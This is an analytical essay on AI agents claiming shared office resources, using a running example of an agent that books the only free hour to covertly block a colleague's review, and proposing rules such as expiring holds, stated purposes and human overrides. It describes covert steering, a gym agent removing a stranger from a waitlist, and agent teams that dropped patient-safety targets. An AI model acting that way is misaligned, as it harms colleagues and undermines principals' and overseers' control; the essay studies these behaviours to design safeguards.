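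Colleagues similarly assume that an hour is marked busy on a calendar because somebody wants to use it. An agent that books an hour to stop Omar's review exploits that assumption. The demo will take place, so the entry can be entirely accurate and still mislead him.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, though they are obvious to the target. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the pressure either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons, which makes it persuasion. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire. In an office, a rule that banned only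 hidden purposes would let an agent block the review as long as it admitted what it was doing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses covertness as one of four properties for characterizing manipulation, along with incentive, intent and harm. Mei's agent has an incentive to stop the review if its training rewards it whenever her plan goes ahead. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning to stop the review. The booking is covert to the degree that Omar doesn't know how the agent is trying to change what he does, and it harms him if he would have been better off without it.

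None of these is easy to establish. An agent may have an incentive but never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because they may not understand how the system works and the question may prompt them to say yes. Harm can also be disputed. Carroll and colleagues mention that many more people register as organ donors when registration is the default. That default exploits inertia but may well be a good thing.

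Some definitions would exclude Omar. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a *user* towards a hidden objective. Omar doesn't use Mei's agent and may never talk to it, so someone who checked only its conversations with users would find nothing wrong. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fits him better: influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

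### Can changing someone's options manipulate them?

Mei's agent takes away an hour Omar could have used, without flattering him or arguing with him. Some philosophers would say that this can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, distorts how a person chooses without changing their options. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating someone to riding a horse, and limiting their options to herding cattle. He would call the second "maneuvering". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also separates the two, counting forced restriction of someone's choices as coercion. In an example Greenspan discusses, Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends want to do it for him. This fits the view well, because his friends have as many options as before.

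The opposite view also has a good example, from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. She has no false beliefs, yet the man seems to have manipulated her.

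The political scientist William Riker called this kind of tactic "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering and amendments added to a bill to make it fail. Everyone may understand the choice and vote freely, but somebody else has already decided what the options are. *An Intellectual Odyssey* opens with Riker's description of a "misty swamp" of possible subjects for decision, from which politicians form the set that people actually consider. Mei's agent could protect her plan in the same way, by keeping the reviewers from ever meeting, so that nobody would have to vote against a review.

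It is hard to separate changing someone's options from changing their beliefs. Someone who threatens to end a friendship unless they get their way changes the other person's options, but the threat works through feelings. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, changing his surroundings to change his beliefs. A calendar entry can affect both options and beliefs. If the agent has booked the only suitable room, the software refuses Omar even if he knows everything. But the agent's claim on the four guests' time holds largely because Omar assumes that the demo needs that hour.

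The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says that manipulation has its effect "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. This suggests a way to separate these effects. Suppose Omar learned that the demo could run at any hour and that the agent chose this one to stop his review. If he could then get the hour back by asking the guests or their manager, Priya, the booking worked only because he didn't know. If he still couldn't get a room, it makes more sense to say that the agent shut him out. An honest label would solve the problem with the guests' time, but solving the problem with the room would require freeing it.

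### A test for steering

What counts as manipulation is partly a matter of definition. It is easier to test whether the agent was steering Omar, by asking whether it would still book the hour if he were going to do the same thing whether or not it did.

Suppose the demo is worth 1 to Mei at any hour. She expects the review to go badly for her plan, so blocking it is worth 4 more to her, and her agent takes this into account. The table shows what each booking is worth to her.

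| | Omar drops his review if the hour is busy | Omar holds his review regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent books Thursday at 10:00 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Agent books another hour | 1 | 1 |

The agent normally gains 4 by choosing Thursday, but it gains nothing if Omar's response is held fixed. It chose Thursday because of how he would respond, so the booking was steering.

An agent might still choose Thursday when the hours are equally good, because it has to choose something. A small drawback to Thursday would rule out that explanation. Suppose the projector is worse on Thursday, so a demo that day is worth only 0.9. An agent that wants to stop the review still picks Thursday, for a total of 4.9. If the review will go ahead anyway, the agent moves the demo, because 1 is better than 0.9. An agent that stays with Thursday even then must have some other reason.

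*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a closely related way. An agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

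For Mei's agent, this means supposing that the review is off whatever the agent does. Another hour is then worth 1 + 4, the same as Thursday, so the agent intended to stop the review. This fixes Omar's response at "no review", whereas in the table he holds the review regardless. Both assumptions remove the agent's influence over what he does, and they give the same answer in this example.

They can disagree if the agent has more than one reason. Suppose the demo is worth 1 on Thursday but only 0.5 later. Even if Omar holds his review regardless, the agent still books Thursday, so it passes the fixed-response test. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for several reasons by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the other action as good:

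- If only the blocked review is guaranteed, a later demo is worth 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, which is less than 5.
- If only the full value of an early demo is guaranteed, a later hour is worth 1.
- If both are guaranteed, a later hour is worth 5, so the agent intended both.

The simpler test therefore finds only claims that the agent would not otherwise have made. It misses this claim, even though most of what Mei gains comes from stopping the review.

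An outsider can't usually see what an agent believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best action however the situation is altered, and it must prefer the action in question only when it is strictly better than the alternative. Without the second assumption, an agent could stay with Thursday out of habit, which would hide that it had wanted to stop the review.

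They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the person medical attention.

Another example shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence told the model what the text was about, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. The same could happen with a calendar. A message that Omar will hold his review regardless also reminds the agent that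 he needs the hour, so the agent might move the demo out of consideration for him. It would be safer to keep his response fixed by giving the reviewers another free hour without mentioning him.

Language models also word their answers differently from one attempt to the next. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing broader features of an agent's actions instead of individual words. Here, that feature would be the hour the agent books. One comparison may still not be enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores how intentional an agent's behaviour appears. It treats middling scores as too little evidence for a verdict, then adds similar scenarios and averages the results. A single suspicious booking will often not provide enough evidence to judge the agent's intent.

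### Steering can be harmless

Many useful claims count as steering under this test. When Mei and Omar wanted to meet but preferred different days, Mei's agent booked Thursday so that Omar would come then. If Omar had been certain to come on Friday whatever Mei did, the agent would have booked Friday. It booked Thursday because of how he would respond, and he was better off than if they had both guessed the day.

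Putting a name on a ticket is an even clearer case of steering, because it works only if other people notice it. People know what the name is for, and most are glad to see it. So steering alone can't be what is wrong with blocking Omar's review.

This is a problem for any attempt to train agents not to steer at all. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method that removes an agent's incentive to influence chosen parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. The paper calls these parts "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

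In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent trained with the new method scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, in which case the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short way. Similarly, an agent that treated Omar's plans as delicate would value the Thursday hour at 1, like any other hour, but could still use it if he cancelled the review for his own reasons.

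The method removes the motive for harm, but not every harmful effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that it is safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, users' tastes drifted even when the system picked articles at random. Similarly, if a calendar has one free hour, an agent could pick it by chance and end Omar's review. The method could also remove helpful steering. If the agent assumed that Omar would pick a day at random, using the odds worked out earlier, it would value Thursday and Friday equally, at 1.2, and have no reason to book early so that he could follow.

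### Five conditions

Steering can be helpful, so whether a claim is acceptable depends on other facts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about influence in general. It says the moral difference between similar actions may depend on whose interests the actions serve, what the person being influenced understands, and whether that person can still choose freely. Five conditions seem useful for judging claims on shared resources.

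**Authority to claim.** The agent should have permission to take the resource, given by the people who control it. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and on that view an investigator might not need to ask about hidden purposes. This test works well for the gym agent, which cancelled someone else's place, but less well for Mei's agent, because anyone in the team may book a free hour. One could answer that permission to schedule meetings doesn't include permission to decide whose plans get reviewed, but then the investigator has to consider the agent's purpose again.

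**Need for the task.** A claim should take no more than the task requires. If the demo can run at any hour, it doesn't need the only hour when all four reviewers are free. People can apply this condition without working out the agent's motives, and it also catches careless bookings. But the agent may not know what other people need, and if flexible meetings always had to give way, people would soon describe all their meetings as fixed. The condition also misses an agent that needs the hour but also wants to stop the review.

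**Openness about purpose.** People affected by a claim should be able to find out why the agent made it, so that they can decide whether to object. An agent or its principal may also be less willing to make a claim that they would have to explain. But people have good reasons to keep some purposes private. Mei shouldn't have to reveal that she has a medical appointment, and hiding it isn't covert influence, because she needs the hour whatever her colleagues do. They need only a label such as "private, can't move". Longer explanations may not help, particularly if an agent attaches one to each of a hundred bookings and nobody reads them.

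**Ease of undoing.** A bad booking does less damage if Omar can easily get the hour back, whatever the reason for the booking. But the person who lost out has to undo it, and may not know there is anything to undo. Relying on people to undo bookings could also encourage agents to claim everything and wait for complaints. Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean deliberate efforts to make something harder than it needs to be. A booking that Omar could reverse only by writing to four people would be a mild example, even if its owner called it provisional. But if bookings are too easy to undo, Mei can't rely on an hour that anyone may take from her.

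**Acceptability to those affected.** The people who lose out from a claim should be able to accept it if they know the facts. Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it breaks the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Colleagues expect to compete for rooms, but probably not to have their reviews blocked in secret. The test should be whether people would accept the practice without knowing whether they would gain or lose by it, since hardly any booking would survive if every loser could veto it. Most would probably let agents book free hours early, but few would let them use bookings to protect their principals from criticism.

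Openness matters most for deciding whether steering is covert, since a purpose that everyone understands isn't hidden. The other conditions help decide whether the claim is acceptable, and a claim can fail them even when the agent isn't steering anyone. The most useful conditions in practice are probably whether the claim was needed and how easily it can be undone, because people can often check these without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

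### Six versions of the same booking

In each of these versions, Mei's agent books Thursday at 10:00 and Omar loses his review unless he gets the hour back.

| Version | Why the agent picks this hour | What the entry says | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The demo needs all four guests together, and no other hour works | "Demo, needs all four" | Not steering |
| Aimed but silent | To stop the review | "Demo" | Covert influence |
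| Aimed and announced | To stop the review | "Demo, at this hour to prevent the review" | Open steering |
| Mei's order | Mei tells it to book this hour, to stop the review | "Demo" | Covert influence by Mei |
| Falsely titled | To stop the review | "Customer call, can't move" | Covert influence with deception |
| Same effect, no aim | It is the first free hour the agent finds | "Demo" | Not steering, but avoidable displacement |

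In the honest version, the agent would book the hour no matter how Omar responded. It has authority, needs the hour, and says why. Omar may still have the better claim, because his review might be worth more than the demo, but Priya can settle that without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

The numerical example shows the silent version. The title "Demo" is true, and the agent has permission to make bookings, so a check of titles and permissions would find nothing wrong. But the demo doesn't need the hour, and Omar can't tell that the agent chose it because of his review. The booking may be easy to delete, but that helps him only if he thinks it is worth asking about.

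Announcing the aim removes the secrecy. Omar now knows that the demo could move, and he can show Priya the entry. The booking still fails the condition of need, and few colleagues would accept it. It is closer to coercion than to manipulation if Omar has no other hour available, and closer to ordinary pressure if he can get this one back. Few agents or principals would want to make such a reason public, so requiring a stated reason might prevent some of these bookings.

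If Mei tells the agent only to "book Thursday at 10:00", it will do so however Omar responds, so under the fixed-response test the agent isn't steering him. But Mei chose the hour to stop him, so the test should apply to her instruction as well. If she also tells the agent why, and it would drop the booking once the review was certain to go ahead, the agent is steering too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists people who use their agents to manipulate others as a separate problem from agents that steer people themselves. Priya could openly postpone the review, but Mei has no authority to postpone it by filling the calendar, and her order doesn't give the agent any authority she lacks.

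A false title is worse than one that only leaves out the purpose, because it also gives Omar a false belief. He might give up the hour for a customer when he would have asked Mei to move a demo. The words "can't move" make the claim harder to undo, because they discourage him from asking for the hour back. Someone could show that the title was false without proving that the agent wanted to stop the review.

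The last version harms Omar as much as the silent one. The agent didn't know about his review, or gave it no weight, so his response didn't affect its choice. Calling this covert influence would be unfair to the agent's owner, but the demo could have gone elsewhere and Omar should get the hour back. If the agent had just labelled the demo as movable, he would have known he could ask.

### Do agents have intentions?

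Carroll and colleagues use "intent" without making any claim about an agent's mind or moral status, and they hold designers responsible for making the system safe. This avoids the objection that an AI agent can't manipulate anyone because it can't intend anything. The fixed-response test assumes even less, because it depends only on whether the agent would act differently if it couldn't affect what Omar did. Someone can investigate that without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

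*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests another answer, which is to infer the intention from the aims of the designer, the product or the user, or from effects that someone should have foreseen. This helps with Mei's order, where the aim is hers. It is harder to apply when an agent has learned a tactic that nobody asked for, although a developer who had seen this happen before should probably have foreseen it.

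The philosopher Michael Klenk goes further and defines manipulation partly by carelessness. On his account, a manipulator doesn't care whether the influence shows people good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This definition could cover an agent with no hidden plan. It might also cover an agent that books the first free hour, which seems too broad, since negligent and hostile bookings call for different responses. The conditions of need and ease of undoing can address carelessness, so it doesn't have to count as covert influence.

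### Don't employees do this every day?

People often make claims for tactical reasons. They block out a morning so nobody can invite them to a meeting, or schedule a discussion when they know a critic will be away. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, partly because he uses the word for many small acts that spare people awkwardness. A ban on all steering would therefore hold an agent to a much stricter standard than the person it works for.

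That is a good reason to allow ordinary steering, but it doesn't excuse every tactic employees use. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for the interview. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, bookings will always get in somebody's way, but that doesn't entitle anyone to book an hour in order to ruin a colleague's review.

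Agents can also do this more often than people can. An employee who blocks a review has to think of it, find the time and face the colleague afterwards. An agent could do it every morning for everyone it works for, and they might not know. This is a reason to check agents more closely than employees, even if the same moral standard applies to both. A sensible starting point is that Mei's agent may do what she could openly do herself.

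### Disclosure doesn't bring back the hour

If Omar learns that the agent booked the hour to stop his review, the influence may be less covert, but he still doesn't have the hour. Openness and ease of undoing therefore have to be separate conditions.

Knowing the purpose can still help him decide what to do. With the earlier numbers, asking Mei to move the demo is worth the trouble only if he thinks she is more than 20% likely to agree. Reading in the entry that the demo can move might raise his estimate from 10% to 90%, so he would ask.

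The information has to be true and has to reach him while his reviewers still have time to read the plan. Even then, if Mei wants to stop the review, she may refuse to move the demo regardless of the label, and he will need Priya to overrule her.

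## How can a rule about claiming first be written precisely?

Omar would need Priya less often if the team had agreed in advance what an agent may claim, for how long, and what happens when somebody objects. AI developers publish rules for their models that cover some of this but include little about bookings or tickets, so a team has to write most of the rule itself.

### What developers' rules already cover

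In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to explain how the model should behave. It says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The disclosure test fits Mei's agent quite well, since few agents would write "to prevent Omar's review" in a calendar entry. But the passage is mainly about persuasion, so applying it to a booking is an inference.

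The constitution also compares Claude to a good professional, who keeps to what the client has authorised and doesn't harm or deceive outsiders on the client's behalf. Claude should be considerate towards people who aren't its principals, but treat their instructions as information, not as orders. If Omar writes "please give this hour back" on the entry, Claude should consider the request but doesn't have to obey it. For long tasks, the constitution encourages Claude to keep working by making its choices clear and easy to reverse, and to pause mainly before doing something destructive. This seems to favour early holds if they are honestly labelled.

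OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Spec now rests on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. A team that writes down a norm about holds may therefore give the model something to follow, even if nobody repeats it in each request.

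OpenAI introduced more specific rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, which newer versions have replaced, OpenAI (2025) required an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" covering which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In one example, an agent booking a trip to London gets a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. The agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and it should disrupt people as little as possible, including those who don't use it. It may not acquire resources unless its instructions authorise this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

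Omar has no part in this agreement, because it is between the agent and its user. The 2025 Spec suggests recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, but none of the suggested fields is for burdens on colleagues. Every scope also needs a time after which the agent must stop, but stopping the agent doesn't end its claims. If Mei's agent stops at 18:00, its holds stay on the calendar and no agent is left to release them.

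Anthropic's advice on human-agent teams comes closer to everyday claims. It has teams keep a roster of people and agents and agree on who does what. People choose which agents may propose new work, and an agent earns autonomy separately for each type of task, so it might be allowed to assign itself small bugs but not to book meetings. The advice has no rule for holds. It also depends on people writing things down, because agents learn about a team from searchable text. Omar hadn't written down his plan to look for a time after lunch, so an agent that checked first would have found no sign of it.

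### How sixteen agents shared a list of tasks

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much simpler arrangement based on locks. In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They had no manager and couldn't message one another. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system, at a cost of just under $20,000.

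An agent claimed a task by creating a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", in a shared folder. It then did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, sent its own changes to the shared project and removed the file.

Git, the software that stored the project, prevented two agents from holding the same task. Each agent worked on its own copy and sent its changes to a central one. Git normally rejects changes from a copy that lacks the latest central version. If two agents create the same file at almost the same moment, Git accepts the one that arrives first and rejects the other. The second agent has to fetch the latest version before trying again, finds the first agent's file there, and picks another task. This works however close together the attempts are, because the central copy accepts only one change at a time.

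Git rejected the second claim, but an agent that ignored the folder could still have edited the same code. The method also depended on both agents choosing the same name for the task. If one had called it "parse_if_statement" and the other "fix_if_parsing", Git would have accepted both files.

Locks also stopped helping when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. The agents then hit different bugs in different files. A rule about claims therefore has to define what counts as one task or one slot, or people and agents will hold separate claims to the same thing.

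An agent can also stop running while it holds a lock. Carlini saw an agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. He doesn't mention a time limit on the locks, so an agent that stopped mid-task would presumably have left its lock file behind.

### Claims that end by themselves

Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to deal with holders that disappear. In the systems they studied, many computers kept local copies of files from a central server. A copy saves time but becomes outdated if someone changes the original. Under a lease, the server promises a computer that for a set time, such as ten seconds, nobody will change the file without that computer's consent. Anyone who wants to change the file can ask the holder to agree or wait for the lease to end, so a holder that has crashed can delay the change by at most ten seconds.

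A short lease is safer, but the computer has to renew it more often. Even a fairly short lease can remove most contacts with the server. Suppose a computer reads a file R times a second on average and each lease lasts t seconds. After contacting the server for the first read, it can make about Rt more without asking, so one contact covers about 1 + Rt reads. At 0.86 reads a second, roughly the rate Gray and Cheriton used, a ten-second lease covers 9.6 reads and removes about 90% of the contacts. A one-minute lease would remove about 98%, but others might have to wait six times as long if the holder crashed.

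The same reasoning applies to an office. Suppose agents place 20 holds a day and abandon a tenth of them, perhaps because a meeting fell through or an agent crashed. Without an expiry time, two more slots get stuck every day. After 20 working days there have been 40 abandoned holds, and the total keeps rising. (A hold on a particular hour ends when the hour has passed, but by then nobody can use it. An abandoned ticket can stay blocked for years.)

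If every hold expires after four hours, the two abandoned ones block at most 2 × 4 = 8 slot-hours a day, where a slot-hour is one slot blocked for one hour. Expiry limits how long each abandoned hold blocks a slot, but not how many holds agents place. If the agents placed 200 a day and abandoned the same share, 20 of them, they could block 80 slot-hours, so the rule also needs a limit on how many holds each person's agents can have at once.

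A one-hour expiry would cut the original loss to two slot-hours, but guests often take longer than that to reply. If a reply took eight hours, the agent would have to renew a one-hour hold seven times and a four-hour hold once. If renewal is automatic, a crashed agent's holds will still expire, but an agent that runs in an endless loop, as Carlini's did, could renew a forgotten hold forever. After one automatic renewal, a person should have to confirm that they still want the slot.

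The calendar software should end the hold rather than leaving that to the agent. Carlini found that Claude couldn't tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. The software should also count only working hours, because a hold placed at 18:00 would otherwise expire before anybody had seen it. In an office that opens at 9:00, a four-hour hold placed at 6:00 would last until 13:00.

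Files also need a safeguard against late saves. An agent might lease a document, stall for an hour, and then save its version over edits a colleague made after the lease ended. Software can prevent this by giving each lease a higher number than the last and refusing any save made under an old number.

### A draft rule

People follow many rules about sharing without stating them. Qadri and colleagues found that introducing an agent led to breakdowns over these unstated rules, which is a good reason to write some of them down. The draft below has seven fields. The last column fills them in for Mei's demo, assuming the demo could take place at another time.

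| Field | Rule | Mei's demo |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims | The agent uses its own name, not only its principal's | Mei's scheduling agent |
| For whom | A person answers for the claim | Mei |
| Stated purpose | The entry gives the use and whether it can move | "Demo, can move" |
| Extent | The claim covers no more than the task needs | One hour, four guests, one room |
| Expiry | The software releases the hold unless a person confirms it | 13:00 today |
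| Who may override | A named person can release the claim without the agent's agreement | Priya |
| On objection | The hold can't become firm until someone answers. If nobody answers within two working hours, the software releases it | Mei answers Omar, and Priya decides by the end of the day if they disagree |

The first field works only if the agent has its own account. Anthropic's team agents already have their own credentials. The second field matters because a colleague can't settle a disagreement with an agent that has finished running.

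The purpose field covers both openness and need, two of the conditions for an acceptable claim. Its most useful part is whether the demo can move, because that gives Omar a reason to ask. Mei might be tempted to call all her meetings fixed. Priya could discourage this by checking how often "fixed" meetings later move for Mei's own convenience.

An agent could get around the limit on how much it can claim by starting other agents to make claims for it, so the limit should apply to the total held by all of one principal's agents. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly requires an agent's helpers to stay within that agent's scope. The agent also shouldn't take the same slot again as soon as a hold expires. Waiting until the next working day would give other people a chance to claim it.

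An override shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In Anthropic's system for teams of coding agents, the lead agent can ask another to shut down, but that agent may refuse and give a reason. A person can still stop it directly. Priya should likewise be able to release an agent's claim directly, and the agent should treat her release as an instruction not to make that claim again.

On an ordinary calendar, whoever booked first keeps the hour if nobody responds. Under the draft's rule on objections, the claimant loses it instead, since the claimant is better placed to say why the claim matters. The draft should also give Priya a way to decide when both people insist on the hour, such as preferring a meeting that can't move to one that can. If both are fixed and equally important, she could use a lottery.

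Objections can also cause harm, because an agent could object to every booking it sees. The team could require the objector, like the claimant, to name the intended use and say whether it can be moved. Omar's agent might file the objection while he is at lunch, but Omar himself should have to take it to Priya.

### Calendars, files, tickets and machines

A single setting for every resource would be too strict for some and too loose for others. These are suggested starting points for a team to adjust.

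| Resource | The agent may act | It must announce | It must ask | The claim ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar slot | Hold an hour if the guests share another that week | Hold their last shared hour or the only suitable room | Move or delete someone else's booking, or book a repeating meeting | After four working hours, unless a person confirms it |
| File | Edit a part that nobody has marked | Rewrite a whole section | Lock the file or change a part that someone has marked | 15 minutes after the last edit |
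| Ticket | Take a small, unassigned ticket that is ready to start | Take one that a person has recently commented on | Take an assigned ticket or one reserved for people | After two working days without visible progress |
| Computing time | Run a job within its principal's quota | Run a job likely to delay someone else's | Exceed the quota, or stop another user's job | When the job finishes or reaches its time limit |

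Under the calendar settings, Mei's agent could still hold Thursday at 10:00 within seconds, so she would keep most of the benefit of acting first. But the agent would have to announce that it had taken the only hour when all four guests were free. It should post the announcement in a team channel, because it doesn't know that Omar wants the hour. He might see the announcement before lunch, along with the note that the demo can move.

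Agents should rarely lock files. An agent can edit its own copy and propose the changes, which lets other people keep working. If it must lock the original, the team will need software that ends the lock automatically, because a SharePoint check-out lasts until the holder or an administrator ends it. A fifteen-minute limit is long enough for a correction but too short for a major rewrite, which is a reason for the agent to ask before starting one.

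For tickets, progress matters more than elapsed time. A developer may need a week for a hard bug, while an agent that shows nothing for two days has probably failed. Anthropic's shared task list also prevents agents from claiming a task before the tasks it depends on are complete. This restriction is worth copying because an agent could otherwise hold a ticket for weeks while waiting for other work. Since Copilot doesn't receive comments that people add after assigning a ticket, each ticket should name a person who will read them.

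Cluster jobs usually have a time limit already, so they need less change. An agent should request only slightly more time than it expects to use, because an inflated request can make other people's jobs harder to schedule. It should also wait longer after each failed attempt to get a machine, to avoid flooding the queue.

The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a website fails at 3:00 a.m. while everyone is asleep, an agent that has to ask for machines will leave it down until morning. The team could let the agent claim spare machines for an hour, as long as it announces the claim immediately and doesn't stop anyone's job. The team should list the events that count as emergencies, or agents may use the exception more often than intended.

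### Which written arrangements change what agents do?

A written rule may have little effect if no agent feels responsible for applying it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests this with teams of cooperating Claude agents. The tasks put safety in conflict with business goals and involved no disputes over resources, so the results apply to claims only by analogy.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, it had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

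(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers gave up more safety than a single agent did. The share of cases their programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part and left the overall result to the others.

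The researchers tried several remedies, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. It didn't reliably help to have agents review one another's work, to tell every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, or to require programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the written requirements alone by 15.

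The document and the lead seem to have worked in different ways. Increases in testing, finding problems and trying to fix them accounted for about 76% of the lead's effect, but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making them check the whole.

The results were less clear in two other sets of tests. In the first, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. The document and lead together nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. In the second, agents wrote consulting proposals, and an independent ethics lead alone raised the ethics score of an Opus 4.1 team above a single agent's.

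If agents treat claims similarly, a written rule would make each more careful about its own holds but might not lead any of them to look for holds that others had abandoned. The team should therefore name a steward, a person or an agent, to check all claims once a day. The steward could release expired claims and ask for missing labels, while Priya would settle disputes.

An agent in this role would need tight limits, because power over everyone's bookings let the gym agent remove a stranger from a waiting list. It should be unable to claim anything for itself and should keep a record that lets a person restore any claim it releases. The team should also check whether the rule makes agents reluctant to hold anything, because then rooms will stand empty and people will have to do more of their own scheduling.

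### How much to leave to judgment

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can change. For harder cases, it lists considerations for a model to weigh. Under its guidance on side effects, for example, a model should balance ease of reversal and the risk of bad surprises against finishing the task quickly. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining its reasons and keeps firm rules mainly for cases with very high stakes.

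A rule about claims can combine these approaches. Expiry times and a ban on cancelling other people's bookings work well as hard rules, because software can enforce them. The length of a hold could be a default that Priya changes for a team whose guests reply slowly. Someone has to judge whether a demo needs all four guests, because no setting can decide that in advance.

OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader can apply it to a realistic case and another will recognise the answer as clearly within the rule or clearly outside it. "Don't hog rooms" fails this test, while "no more than one unconfirmed hold per meeting" passes. But the precise rule is easier to evade, because an agent could split one workshop into three meetings and hold a room for each. It would help to state the purpose first, such as "leave colleagues a fair chance at anything you don't need", and tell agents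 to follow it when the detailed rules would allow something that defeats it.

Examples also help, if the team chooses difficult ones. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are so obvious that they teach little about hard cases. A rule that an agent shouldn't delete a colleague's meeting for no reason would be just as obvious. Suppose instead that Mei has promised a demo for this week, and it could move only to next week. A useful example would say whether the agent may take the guests' last shared hour for it. The draft would let the agent hold the hour and announce the hold, then leave the choice to Mei and Omar.

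### Too many notices

Announcements can use up the time that agents save. Suppose a team has ten people, each person's agents make 20 claims a day, and every claim sends a notice to the nine other people. Each person then receives 180 notices a day. At ten seconds per notice, reading them takes each person half an hour, or five hours for the whole team. If only one claim in 20 requires a notice, each person receives nine a day and spends a minute and a half reading them.

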